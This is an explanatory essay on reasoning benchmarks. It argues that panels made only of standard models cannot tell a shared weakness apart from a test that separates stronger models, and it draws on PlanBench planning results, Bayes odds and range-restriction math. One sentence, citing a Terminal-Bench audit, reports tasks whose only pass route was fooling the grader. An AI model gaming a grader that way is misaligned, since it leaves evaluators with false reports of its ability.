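# Does a reasoning benchmark separate stronger models or expose weaknesses they all share? How the choice of models affects the answer

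## What a diagnostic benchmark claims, and why low scores are ambiguous

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a suite of curated data and specific tasks, with success metrics fixed in advance. Nobody can test a system on every input it might meet, so a benchmark uses a sample to represent the rest. For example, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering a word problem briefly) and a metric (whether the reply exactly matches the answer key).

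A diagnostic benchmark is a fixed set of questions written or chosen to reveal a particular strength or weakness of language models. The questions can be riddles, logic puzzles or programming tasks, as long as each answer can be marked right or wrong. The benchmark's authors give the questions to a set of models, called the panel, and report the scores. If the whole panel does badly, the result may not hold for language models in general.

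*BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 commonsense questions with traps in them, is a typical example. All eight models tested missed the same three questions in every run, and the paper calls these "reasoning blind spots shared across architectures". The all-wrong rate, or β, is the share of questions that every model in the panel answers wrongly, so β here is 3%. But all eight models came from two families, Claude and GPT, which the paper lists as a limitation. A shared failure is a failure on the same question or task by every model in a stated set at a stated date, so the three questions are shared failures for those eight models in early 2026. Whether the result extends to a wider set depends on coverage, meaning how well the panel represents the models the claim is about, in ability, training type, developer, date and settings. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tested eight models on variants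 of 25 logic puzzles, more carefully notes that newer architectures may reason differently.

### Standard models and reasoning models

The gap in coverage that matters most here is between reasoning models and standard models. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The text it produces along the way is its chain of thought. A standard model either lacks that training or is a hybrid model running with its reasoning mode off.

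The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between systems with and without reasoning using a riddle about something dark that starts up high, gets ground and then drowns. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified that answer for each line of the riddle. The reasoning system tried a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before giving the correct answer, a coffee bean.

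One riddle says little about averages. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, measured what the training does. The company started from a base model and gave it problems whose answers a simple rule could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt *i* earned a reward *r* for a correct final answer and for the required format. Training then compared that reward with the rest of the group:

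A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

This stage of training made attempts with a positive A_i more likely and attempts with a negative A_i less likely. It used no human-written solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run, and the model's answers grew much longer. The model before and after the run is close to a matched pair, meaning two versions of one model that differ, as nearly as possible, only in reasoning training or reasoning mode. Someone who tested only the earlier version might well have reported a weakness in contest mathematics.

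The types overlap somewhat. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) counted words such as "wait", which signal that a model is checking itself, and found that open-source hybrid models still produce them with thinking turned off. Reasoning models also differ from one another. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language test of logical reasoning, the median length of reasoning ranged from 15,200 tokens (word fragments) per question for one model to 52,700 for another, and longer reasoning was not consistently more accurate. A panel can therefore include a reasoning model but leave out the strong ones.

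### What a score is evidence of

Nobody can observe reasoning directly, and psychologists had the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which benchmark researchers still cite, addresses this problem. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For Cronbach and Meehl, it matters whenever someone interprets a score as a measure of a quality that has no agreed operational definition. Later users of the term often overlook their point that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A score of 5% on a planning benchmark may show that the tested models failed those questions without being good evidence that language models cannot plan.

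Of the checks they list, the comparison of groups bears most directly on panels. If theory leads us to expect two groups to differ on a test, we can check whether they do. Their example is a scale of attitudes toward the church, which its makers validated by showing that church members and people who never attended scored differently. Similar scores would have cast serious doubt on the scale. For a reasoning benchmark, the obvious groups are models that reason well and models that reason less well, so we cannot run this check on a panel that contains only one of them.

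When a panel includes two groups of models expected to differ and both score near zero, the scores alone cannot settle whether the test is at fault or the models share a weakness. By Cronbach and Meehl's logic, the missing difference is evidence against the test. Researchers who believe they have found a universal weakness will take it as their result.

The group comparison concerns separation, the degree to which a test gives higher scores to models that are stronger in the ability it targets. Psychometricians, who study psychological testing, call this discrimination. It is easily confused with discriminant validity, a different property introduced in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). Discriminant validity is evidence that a test's scores do not merely track some other ability. A test lacks it when its scores correlate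 too highly with scores on tests that should measure something different.

Their classic case is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only .30, .23 and .31, but they correlated at .31, .48 and .47 with the matching parts of a general mental alertness test. The test may have ranked people quite well, but it gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait. A reasoning benchmark can fail in the same way, by clearly ranking models on their knowledge or their ability to handle long documents rather than on their reasoning. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that newer models in three families beat older ones on most reasoning benchmarks, and warned that the gains need not reflect reasoning that generalises. If every model scores zero, neither property can be checked, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything.

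### Four readings of a uniformly low score

Suppose, then, that a panel of standard models takes a new reasoning test and every one of them scores close to zero. At least four explanations fit:

- **Stronger models:** better reasoners outside the panel would pass.
- **Shared weakness:** all current models have the weakness, including those outside the panel.
- **Faulty test:** the questions, the answer key, the scoring or the test conditions are broken.
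- **Wrong ability:** the test works, but it measures something other than reasoning.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, a prediction can fail for three reasons: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment didn't test the prediction properly.

Past results support the stronger-models reading. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark based on cases from a detective board game, compared models with computer science undergraduates. Over nine months of 2025, the expected performance of AI rose from the lower quartile of the students to the top 14%. In *HyperLogic*, the two best of seven models scored 77.6% and 74.2%, with the third at least 16.3 points behind, so without those two the test would have looked much harder for AI than it was. The risk of overestimating a test's difficulty is greatest when there is a floor effect, where scores are so close to zero that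 they cannot show real differences between models or indicate how a stronger model would do.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) gives a general version of the shared-weakness reading. The survey classes some failures as "fundamental", meaning that they are usually intrinsic to the architecture of language models and universal across tasks. The causes it reports include the way attention disperses over complex inputs and the training objective of predicting the next word. If an explanation of this kind is correct, choosing a better panel of models will not remove the failures.

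ActiveVision, the visual test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), is one candidate. The paper tests six frontier models at their highest effort settings, a much better panel than most. The best model solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%), while three human participants averaged 96.1%. But the six models solved largely different items. An item that one model solves and the other five miss is not a shared failure, so β must be lower than the low individual scores suggest. The test also targets visual perception, so a low score is weak evidence about reasoning as such.

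Faults in the test are far more common than leaderboard readers would guess. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited 125 tasks that no AI agent had passed legitimately and found that only 78 were credible unsolved tasks. In the other 47, the reference solution failed, the environment broke down, the only way to pass was to fool the grader, or the record did not establish that anyone could solve the task. The results show 0% both for a credible task that agents failed in all 33 trials, typically after producing a lot of output, and for another task on which all 18 attempts crashed before any real work began.

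*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had experts re-examine CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges on which GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32.3%. After the experts derived their own reference solutions and repaired or dropped flawed questions, the model scored 87.5% on the 54 challenges they kept. The two figures cover different numbers of questions, but the model had already scored 82.6% on 56 of the challenges before any were reworded, so most of the apparent weakness seems to have come from the scoring.

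A low score can reflect trouble with the answer format rather than with the ability being tested. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared two Claude models that scored almost the same on a hard mathematics set, at 89.3% and 88.7%. When the researchers constrained the answer format, the models' scores diverged sharply. Someone who saw only the constrained scores would think one model was far worse at mathematics. Cronbach and Meehl recognized the same problem in human testing, where a low score on a mathematics test is no longer clear evidence of weak mathematics if students often misread the questions.

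A benchmark can separate stronger models on some questions and expose a shared weakness on others. On the repaired CritPt set, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 87.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.6%, so the test clearly separates those two models. But GPT-5.6-Sol failed three of the 54 challenges in all four attempts, which makes those three at least candidates for a shared failure. A single question can also do both at different dates, since a failure common to every model in one year may end when a new kind of model arrives, as happened with much of the planning benchmark PlanBench. Asking which reading fits a whole benchmark, without specifying a date, is therefore probably too coarse a question.

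### How far one reasoning model moves the odds

Bayes' rule shows why testing more standard models does not help decide between the readings. The example below leaves out the two readings in which the test is at fault, and starts at even odds between the other two, that the benchmark separates stronger models or that it exposes a weakness they all share. The odds after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of that result under each reading. The likelihoods below are illustrative, not estimates from data.

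| Result | Likelihood if stronger models would pass | Likelihood if all share the weakness | Odds for stronger models | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models score near zero | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A reasoning model then scores 50% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| A reasoning model instead scores near zero | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 to 1 | 30% |

Both readings predict that standard models will fail, so their failure is no evidence either way, and ten more such failures would leave the odds unchanged. Testing a single reasoning model is far more informative, and a pass would nearly settle the question. The 0.05 allows for the small chance that the model passes because of something other than reasoning, such as answers that leaked into its training data.

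A failure by the reasoning model is weaker evidence than a pass, because that particular model may not be strong enough to pass even if a stronger one could. A failure changes the odds by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 12 for a pass. If a second reasoning model also failed, independently of the first, the probability that the benchmark separates stronger models would drop to about 15%. But the failures are probably not independent when developers train on similar data by similar methods, so the drop would be smaller.

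A near-zero score from the reasoning model is weaker evidence of a shared weakness when the other two readings are included. Suppose each of the four readings starts with a probability of 25%, and that a faulty test and a wrong-ability test also make such a score 95% likely. The score then raises the probability of a shared weakness only from 25% to 29%, while the two readings in which the test is the problem have a combined probability of 58%. On these numbers, an author who wants to claim a universal weakness gains more from checking the test than from adding another model that fails it.

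### What authors of benchmarks usually check

Bean and colleagues studied how often authors do this kind of work. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 items about every article. Two reviewers coded each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate (.524, where 1 is perfect), so small differences between the percentages deserve little weight.

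Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Of all the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, covering phenomena with several possible meanings or no clear one. (The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), says more loosely that around half of the benchmarks targeted abstract ideas without clearly defining them.) Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 32.4% included a comparison with humans, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

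Several of the review's eight recommendations bear directly on the four readings. The review says that benchmark developers should define the phenomenon precisely, state what it excludes, and report uncertainty. They should test confounding skills separately, above all output formatting, and allow retries so that a formatting slip is not counted as a reasoning failure. Structured output was required by 21.1% of the benchmarks. Developers should also analyse errors to see whether failures correlate with the target ability or with something else, and compare their results with existing tests of similar abilities. In one evaluation the review cites, repeated trials showed that models could do the tasks but seldom did, which a single attempt would have recorded as inability.

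The review recommends a representative sample of questions, but none of its eight recommendations concerns which models to test. An author could follow the whole checklist while testing only standard models, and it would still be equally likely that the benchmark separates stronger models or that it exposes a weakness all models share.

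## Planning tests from 2022 to 2026: how reasoning models changed the verdict

To AI researchers, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. By 2022 some people believed that language models could plan, mostly because the models did well on everyday tasks where they might have recalled the answer. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stricter test, in which one program generates the problems and another checks whether each plan works. Over the following years, members of the same group ran new models on the same 600 problems, so their results show how the verdict changed with the models tested.

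### One problem in two vocabularies

The best-known part of PlanBench is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks around a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can only take a block that has nothing on top of it. One problem starts with the blue block on the orange block and asks for the orange block on the blue one. The solution takes four steps:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
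|---|---|
| Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast object b from object c |
| Put down the blue block | Succumb object b |
| Pick up the orange block | Attack object c |
| Stack the orange block on the blue block | Overcome object c from object b |

Mystery Blocksworld contains the same problems with the words disguised. "Object b craves object c" means the blue block is on the orange block, "harmony" means the hand is empty, and "pain" means it is holding something. The prompt still gives every rule, for example that nobody can attack an object without harmony, so a solver can reach the answer without knowing that the puzzle is about blocks. A second disguise uses random strings of letters and digits. Neither disguise affects a classical planner, a program written to solve such problems, because it works only from the rules.

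Valmeekam and colleagues wanted to know whether a model solved the problems by using the rules or by relying on what it already knew about picking things up and putting them down. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 plain problems, 26 of the problems disguised with misleading words, and 12 of the problems disguised with random strings. They inferred that its success on the plain version was "more likely due to pattern matching rather than reasoning", because a model that was reasoning should have done about as well after the words changed.

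This was a fair judgement about GPT-4. People would probably make more slips with "succumb" and "overcome" too, so some loss is compatible with reasoning, but GPT-4's successes fell by 87%. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) later strengthened the case in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. They gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the disguised words back into words about blocks, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. But these results could not show whether a language model trained differently would do better.

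### Eleven models in September 2024

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested them within about a week. The "LRMs" in their title are large reasoning models. The table shows how many problems each model solved zero-shot, meaning with no worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Plain, of 600 | Disguised, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
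| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 205 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 0 (of 500) |
| **o1-mini** (reasoning) | 340 | 115 |
| **o1-preview** (reasoning) | 587 | 317 |

A tenth standard model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 143 plain problems but has no disguised score, because its safety filter blocked the answers.

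On the disguised problems, the nine standard models show a floor effect, scoring between 0% and 0.8% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Including the two reasoning models on the same questions widens the range to between 0% and 52.8% and raises the standard deviation to about 16 points, some 60 times as large.

The all-wrong rate, β, changes just as much. The nine standard models gave seven correct answers in total, so β was at least 98.8%. Adding o1-preview and o1-mini puts β between 27% and 47%, depending on how much the models' correct answers overlap. Calculating it exactly would require every model's result on every question. Stanford AIMS's *PlanBench* page publishes this kind of data for 11,076 items and 42 subjects, but few benchmarks have it.

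The plain version, by contrast, already separated the standard models, with scores from 0.5% to 62.6%, so they did not all fail at planning problems. Part of that spread came from the prompt, since Gemini 1 Pro went from 3 correct to 68 when it saw a worked example. Nearly all of the standard models did fail when the problems were stated without familiar words.

The two versions also ranked the models differently. On plain problems, o1-mini came behind LLaMA 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus, so someone who used only that version could have concluded that reasoning training added little. On disguised problems, o1-mini solved 115, LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 5 and Claude 3 Opus solved none. The disguised version looked useless for comparing models until the comparison included reasoning models, and then it was more informative than the plain version.

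### Where o1-preview still failed

The researchers did not treat these scores as proof that o1-preview could plan in general, and they ran three further tests. PlanBench had been public since 2022, so the model might have seen the disguised wording in training. They made a new disguise from random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems, down from 52.8%. Prior exposure may explain some of that drop, but the prompt also changed to a formal description of the rules, so the two effects are hard to separate. Earlier models had scored zero on problems disguised with random strings, so 37.3% is strong evidence that o1-preview had not merely memorised the old vocabulary.

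Size was a bigger obstacle for o1-preview. The original 600 problems have three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. On 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which need at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

The third test used 100 problems with impossible goals, where the right response is that no plan exists. o1-preview recognised 27% of them as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19%, and gave a full but wrong plan for the other 54%. Earlier models had generally recognised none, so even this poor result separates o1-preview from the standard models. But o1-preview also made a new error, declaring 11.5% of the solvable problems in the random-string version impossible.

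After September 2024, researchers could still reasonably suspect that models shared a weakness on long plans. Testing this required harder problems and stronger models.

### 360 harder tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) supplied both in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and Transport (delivering packages). Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks, and plans can run to more than 1,000 steps. Every model had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a validation program checked the plans. The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string and ran all 360 tasks again. A 2026 revision of the paper includes Gemini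 3.1 Pro.

| Solver | Plain, of 360 | Disguised, of 360 | Loss from disguising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none possible |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Testing only the standard models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, would have shown the familiar near-total failure. With the reasoning models included, the scores cover most of the range from zero to the best classical planner's score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro outscores that planner on the plain tasks.

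The drop in score when names are disguised also separates the models, including some with similar plain scores. DeepSeek-R1 solves 157 plain tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solves 161, but with the names disguised, DeepSeek-R1 solves 64 fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 19 fewer. GPT-5 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 44 tasks on the plain version but by only 10 on the disguised one. The disguise was first used to show that language models in general relied on familiar words, but it also turned out to measure how much each model relies on them.

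That measure cannot be used on a model that scores zero to begin with, and GPT-4.1's loss of 100% is based on only 20 tasks. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences may also be due to luck. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with the names disguised than with them visible, though replacing names with random strings is unlikely to have helped it. Its overall loss of 14 tasks is therefore less certain than DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64.

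### Other explanations for the jump

None of these comparisons uses two models that differ only in reasoning training. GPT-5 probably differs from GPT-4.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI did not publish how it built o1. Corrêa and colleagues say only that GPT-5's improvement probably comes from its training on problems that require reasoning. The results show that newer models with reasoning training pass a test that standard models failed, but not how much of the gap is due to that training.

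Models might also do well on disguised domains because they recognise them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought shows that it recognised four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from the structure of the rules, but never identified the other four. If its score on the disguised domains depended on recognition, we would expect a much bigger loss in the four it didn't recognise. Its total fell from 104 to 97 (6.7%) in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 (5.0%) in those it didn't. The domains differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is evidence against recognition as the main explanation.

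The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. In 2024, 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, about 65 times as much as the $0.65 they cost with GPT-4o. For this reason, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, call accuracy on its own "misleading and incomplete". They report a case study in which other ways of using more computation on each answer did just as well at the same price. Some of o1-preview's lead over a single cheap attempt by a standard model may therefore come from spending more money on each problem.

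But price can't be the whole explanation. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved 256 of the 600 disguised problems at $2.07 per hundred problems. GPT-4 cost nearly as much, $1.80 per hundred, but solved only one. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each, so anyone who only wants the plans doesn't need a language model.

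A more recent run of the original disguised test suggests that settings matter as well as models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the test to two newer models without added tools, in three runs of 50 problems. Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0% and GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. A language model did the marking, so it was imperfect, but repeating it changed GPT-5.4's score by no more than 6 points.

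It would be odd if GPT-5.4 were really worse at planning than o1-preview. It averaged about 28% across the paper's four PlanBench tasks, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. Most likely, GPT-5.4 did little or no reasoning before it answered. If so, a study can include a recent flagship model and still, in effect, be testing a standard model rather than a reasoning model.

### The original authors' later position

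The PlanBench researchers partly changed their minds. In September 2024 they were already calling o1's result a "quantum improvement", and they described the model as an approximate reasoner, rather than an approximate retriever like earlier models. They stood by their claim about standard models, keeping "LLMs Still Can't Plan" in their title, but asked separately whether reasoning models could plan. This narrowed the original claim, which would have been wrong if applied to any future language model.

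By April 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues described reasoning models as "a clear step up" on PlanBench and said that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 saturated the plain version. They still thought that solving some of the simplest disguised problems was far from the robustness that real applications need. They preferred to call the models "better generators", meaning that they guess correctly more often and that people should pair them with a program that checks the guesses.

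They also left open whether the models reason or retrieve. On their account, training gradually builds the results of checking answers into what the model produces on its own. Whether that counts as reasoning is a dispute about construct validity.

In 2024, when o1's design was secret, they supposed that it was fundamentally different from earlier models. DeepSeek-R1 was open to inspection, and in 2025 they pointed out that this kind of training leaves a model with the same architecture as any other language model. So the architecture cannot be what stopped standard models from solving these particular problems, even though a shared architectural limit would have fitted their scores of zero in 2024.

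### How far the case extends to other tests

The nine standard models were a respectable panel by the usual standards, with both small and very large models from four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The panel fell short only in the types of training it covered, and adding newer models does not necessarily fix that. GPT-4.1, released seven months after o1-preview, solved none of the 360 disguised tasks, though these were harder than the ones o1-preview had faced.

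Testing one reasoning model is also not always enough to tell whether a weakness is shared. La Malfa and colleagues tried GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini on Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies, and both scored 0%. In the same domain, Corrêa and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 solved 33 of 45 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so the comparison is rough, but a researcher who had added only GPT-5-mini to a panel of standard models could easily have reported a weakness common to both types of model.

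The case shows that a near-universal failure can result from testing a narrow range of models, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Planning is nearly ideal for reinforcement learning because a program can generate endless problems and check every answer. Kambhampati and colleagues note that most of the documented gains of reasoning models are on tasks with checkers of this kind. Tests of judgement or interpretation have no such checker, and failures on them may last longer. PlanBench is also well known as an example because its verdict changed. Benchmarks that reasoning models kept failing get less attention as case studies, so a single reversal is poor evidence about the next test.

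Scores on the hardest planning tasks are already ambiguous again, since they could reflect either a test that separates stronger models or a weakness the models all share. On plain Sokoban, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of 45 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 22. On plain Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles, GPT-5 solved 14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16, while a planner solved 34.

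## Choosing the models that select the questions and take the test

The standard models that failed the disguised PlanBench problems looked like a broad panel until reasoning models arrived. Test designers can guard against such a gap by deciding which kinds of models the panel has to include before running anything. Many benchmark designers also use models to decide which questions to keep. They need to choose those models with the same care, because a narrow set can distort the results even if the final panel is excellent.

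### From the claim to the panel

The first step is to write a sentence naming the models that the claim is about. For example, "General-purpose models available to the public on 1 December 2026, used without tools, cannot do this" gives a date and conditions, so a researcher can work out which models to include. No panel can support the claim "Language models cannot do this", because it covers every language model, including ones that don't exist yet. A claim about standard models alone is also fine, and a panel of standard models can support it.

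Researchers have to choose models deliberately because random sampling doesn't work well here. Nobody has a complete list of language models, and the public lists consist largely of modified copies of a few open models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of what researchers can still learn from benchmarks that have become too easy, took eight models from each period, usually six months, and spread them over ability levels instead of taking only the strongest. This rule is workable, and the table below extends it to other properties.

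| Property | What to include | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weak, middling and the strongest available models | Models of similar ability cannot reveal separation |
| Reasoning training | Reasoning models and standard models | A weakness may belong to only one type |
| Developer | At least four companies | Models from one company often share mistakes |
| Size | A small and a large model from one family | Scale alone may explain a gap |
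| Release date | Several half-years, including the latest | Old models cannot support a claim about new ones |
| Reasoning effort | One model at its lowest and highest settings | A strong model may fail because it barely reasoned |

Model properties such as release date and reasoning training tend to go together. If every standard model in a panel dates from 2024 and every reasoning model from 2026, nobody can tell whether reasoning training or two years of other improvements produced the gap. Including an early reasoning model and a recent model with its reasoning switched off helps separate the two. Researchers should also choose the models before they see any results, using scores on established tests as a guide to ability. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop adding models as soon as all those tested so far have failed.

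*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* shows what goes wrong when the reference models include no reasoning models. The researchers had a language model read pairs of correct solutions and guess which came from the more capable model. They converted these guesses into ability estimates using reference models from the previous half-year whose abilities they already knew. The references for the early 2025 models dated from late 2024, and none was a reasoning model. In mathematics, the estimates were fairly accurate for three standard models but 2.1 to 3.0 units too low for five reasoning models. That error equals roughly a year of progress, since the study's best mathematics models of late 2024 and late 2025 are 2.4 units apart on the same scale. Hiding the reasoning text from the judging model roughly halved the squared error, though the difference was not statistically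 significant.

### Reference points at the bottom and the top

A panel needs at least one model that is expected to do badly. If this weak anchor scores as well as the strong models, the most likely explanations are guessing, leaked answers or faulty scoring. A program that gives the same answer every time is an even simpler check. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that five of 21 models scored below such a program on a test called R-Judge. The scoring formula gave no credit for correctly identifying harmless cases, so a program could score well by labeling every case harmful.

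At the other end, a human group or an algorithm can show that the questions can be solved. The classical planner showed this for PlanBench by solving all 600 disguised problems. Human references are harder to choose. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, which covers more than a hundred subjects. Each could presumably answer questions in their own field, but hardly anyone would do well on the whole exam. Comparing a model's score with "human experts" on such a test therefore means comparing it with the combined knowledge of many specialists.

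### How matched pairs help, and how well they match

Suppose DeepSeek-R1 solves a question and Gemma 3 27B, a standard model from Google, does not. The two differ in size, developer, training data and reasoning training, so the result is weak evidence of which difference mattered. If DeepSeek-V3 also fails the question, reasoning training becomes a much better explanation, because DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model.

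*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from right and wrong answers. The ability estimates show how much the choice of partner matters. The table compares the May 2025 version of R1 with three standard models.

| R1 (May 2025) compared with | Lead in science | Lead in mathematics |
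|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (unrelated) | 1.26 | 1.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.83 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.44 | 1.30 |

R1's lead over its closest relative is about a third of its lead over Gemma in science and about 70% of it in mathematics. Someone who compared only unrelated models would conclude that reasoning training helps a great deal in both subjects, while the closest pair suggests that it helps mostly in mathematics.

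Even this pair is imperfect. DeepSeek has said that it borrowed reinforcement learning techniques from R1 when it trained the March version of V3, so V3 had already received some of the treatment, and the pair probably understates what reasoning training does. R1 is also two months newer. Other kinds of pair have different flaws:

| Pair | What stays the same | What may spoil the match |
|---|---|---|
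| Base model before and after reinforcement learning | Nearly everything except the training | The base model may fail because it doesn't follow instructions |
| Separate standard and reasoning versions | Base model, size and developer | Other training after the base model may differ too |
| Hybrid model with reasoning on and off | All the trained weights | Reasoning training has already changed the model in both modes |
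| One model at high and low effort | All the trained weights | Both settings involve some reasoning |

The hybrid pair is the easiest to run and has the fewest stray differences, but it measures only the benefit of reasoning at length before a given answer. It misses any lasting improvement that the training made to the model's quick answers. Open-source hybrids that still check their answers with thinking turned off also shrink the gap. In both cases, a small gap is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't matter.

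A pair of models is useful only if the test is neither too easy nor too hard for them. V3 and R1 are early-2025 models, and both may score zero on a hard test written in late 2026. Those scores would provide almost no evidence about reasoning training in current models. A panel therefore needs one pair near the top of the ability range as well as an older, better documented pair.

### What a narrow panel costs

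Researchers often check a test by correlating its scores with scores on other tests of ability. Using models that are close in ability lowers this correlation even if nothing is wrong with the test. Personnel psychologists call this range restriction. An employer can observe the job performance only of the applicants it hired, so a hiring test can look less useful than it is.

A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Assume that each model's score depends on its ability plus some scatter:

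score = a + b × ability + scatter

Let S be the standard deviation of ability in the whole population of models, and σ the standard deviation of the scatter, which we assume is the same at every level of ability. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability:

r² = b²S² / (b²S² + σ²)

Now take a panel whose spread of ability is only a fraction u of the population's, so that its standard deviation is uS. The scatter stays as large as before, and the new correlation r′ satisfies:

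r′² = b²u²S² / (b²u²S² + σ²)

Solving the first equation for σ² gives b²S²(1 − r²)/r². Putting this into the second and taking the square root gives:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For a good test with a correlation of 0.8 in the full population, the panel's spread has the following effect.

| Panel's spread as a fraction of the population's (u) | Expected correlation (r′) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
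| 0.7 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 |

At u = 0.3 the correlation is 0.24 / √(0.36 + 0.0576), or about 0.37, which is low enough that many people would take it as a sign of a poor test.

A panel can easily have a u this small. The science abilities of the 32 models from late 2024 to early 2026 in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* have a standard deviation of about 0.85. Six of the eight models from late 2024, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, have a standard deviation of only 0.18. For a panel of those six, u is about 0.21 and the expected correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.27. The eight models from early 2026 have a similarly small spread, and a panel of only those models would lower the correlation to about 0.28. So replacing a set of old standard models with a set of the latest reasoning models does not increase the panel's spread of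 abilities.

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, the other two late-2024 models, are small and weak. Adding them raises both u and the expected correlation to 0.66. This is a strong argument for including weak anchors, but the higher correlation would come almost entirely from the gap between these two models and the rest, and nobody doubted that the test could separate those. Finding out whether it separates strong models from stronger ones requires several models near the top.

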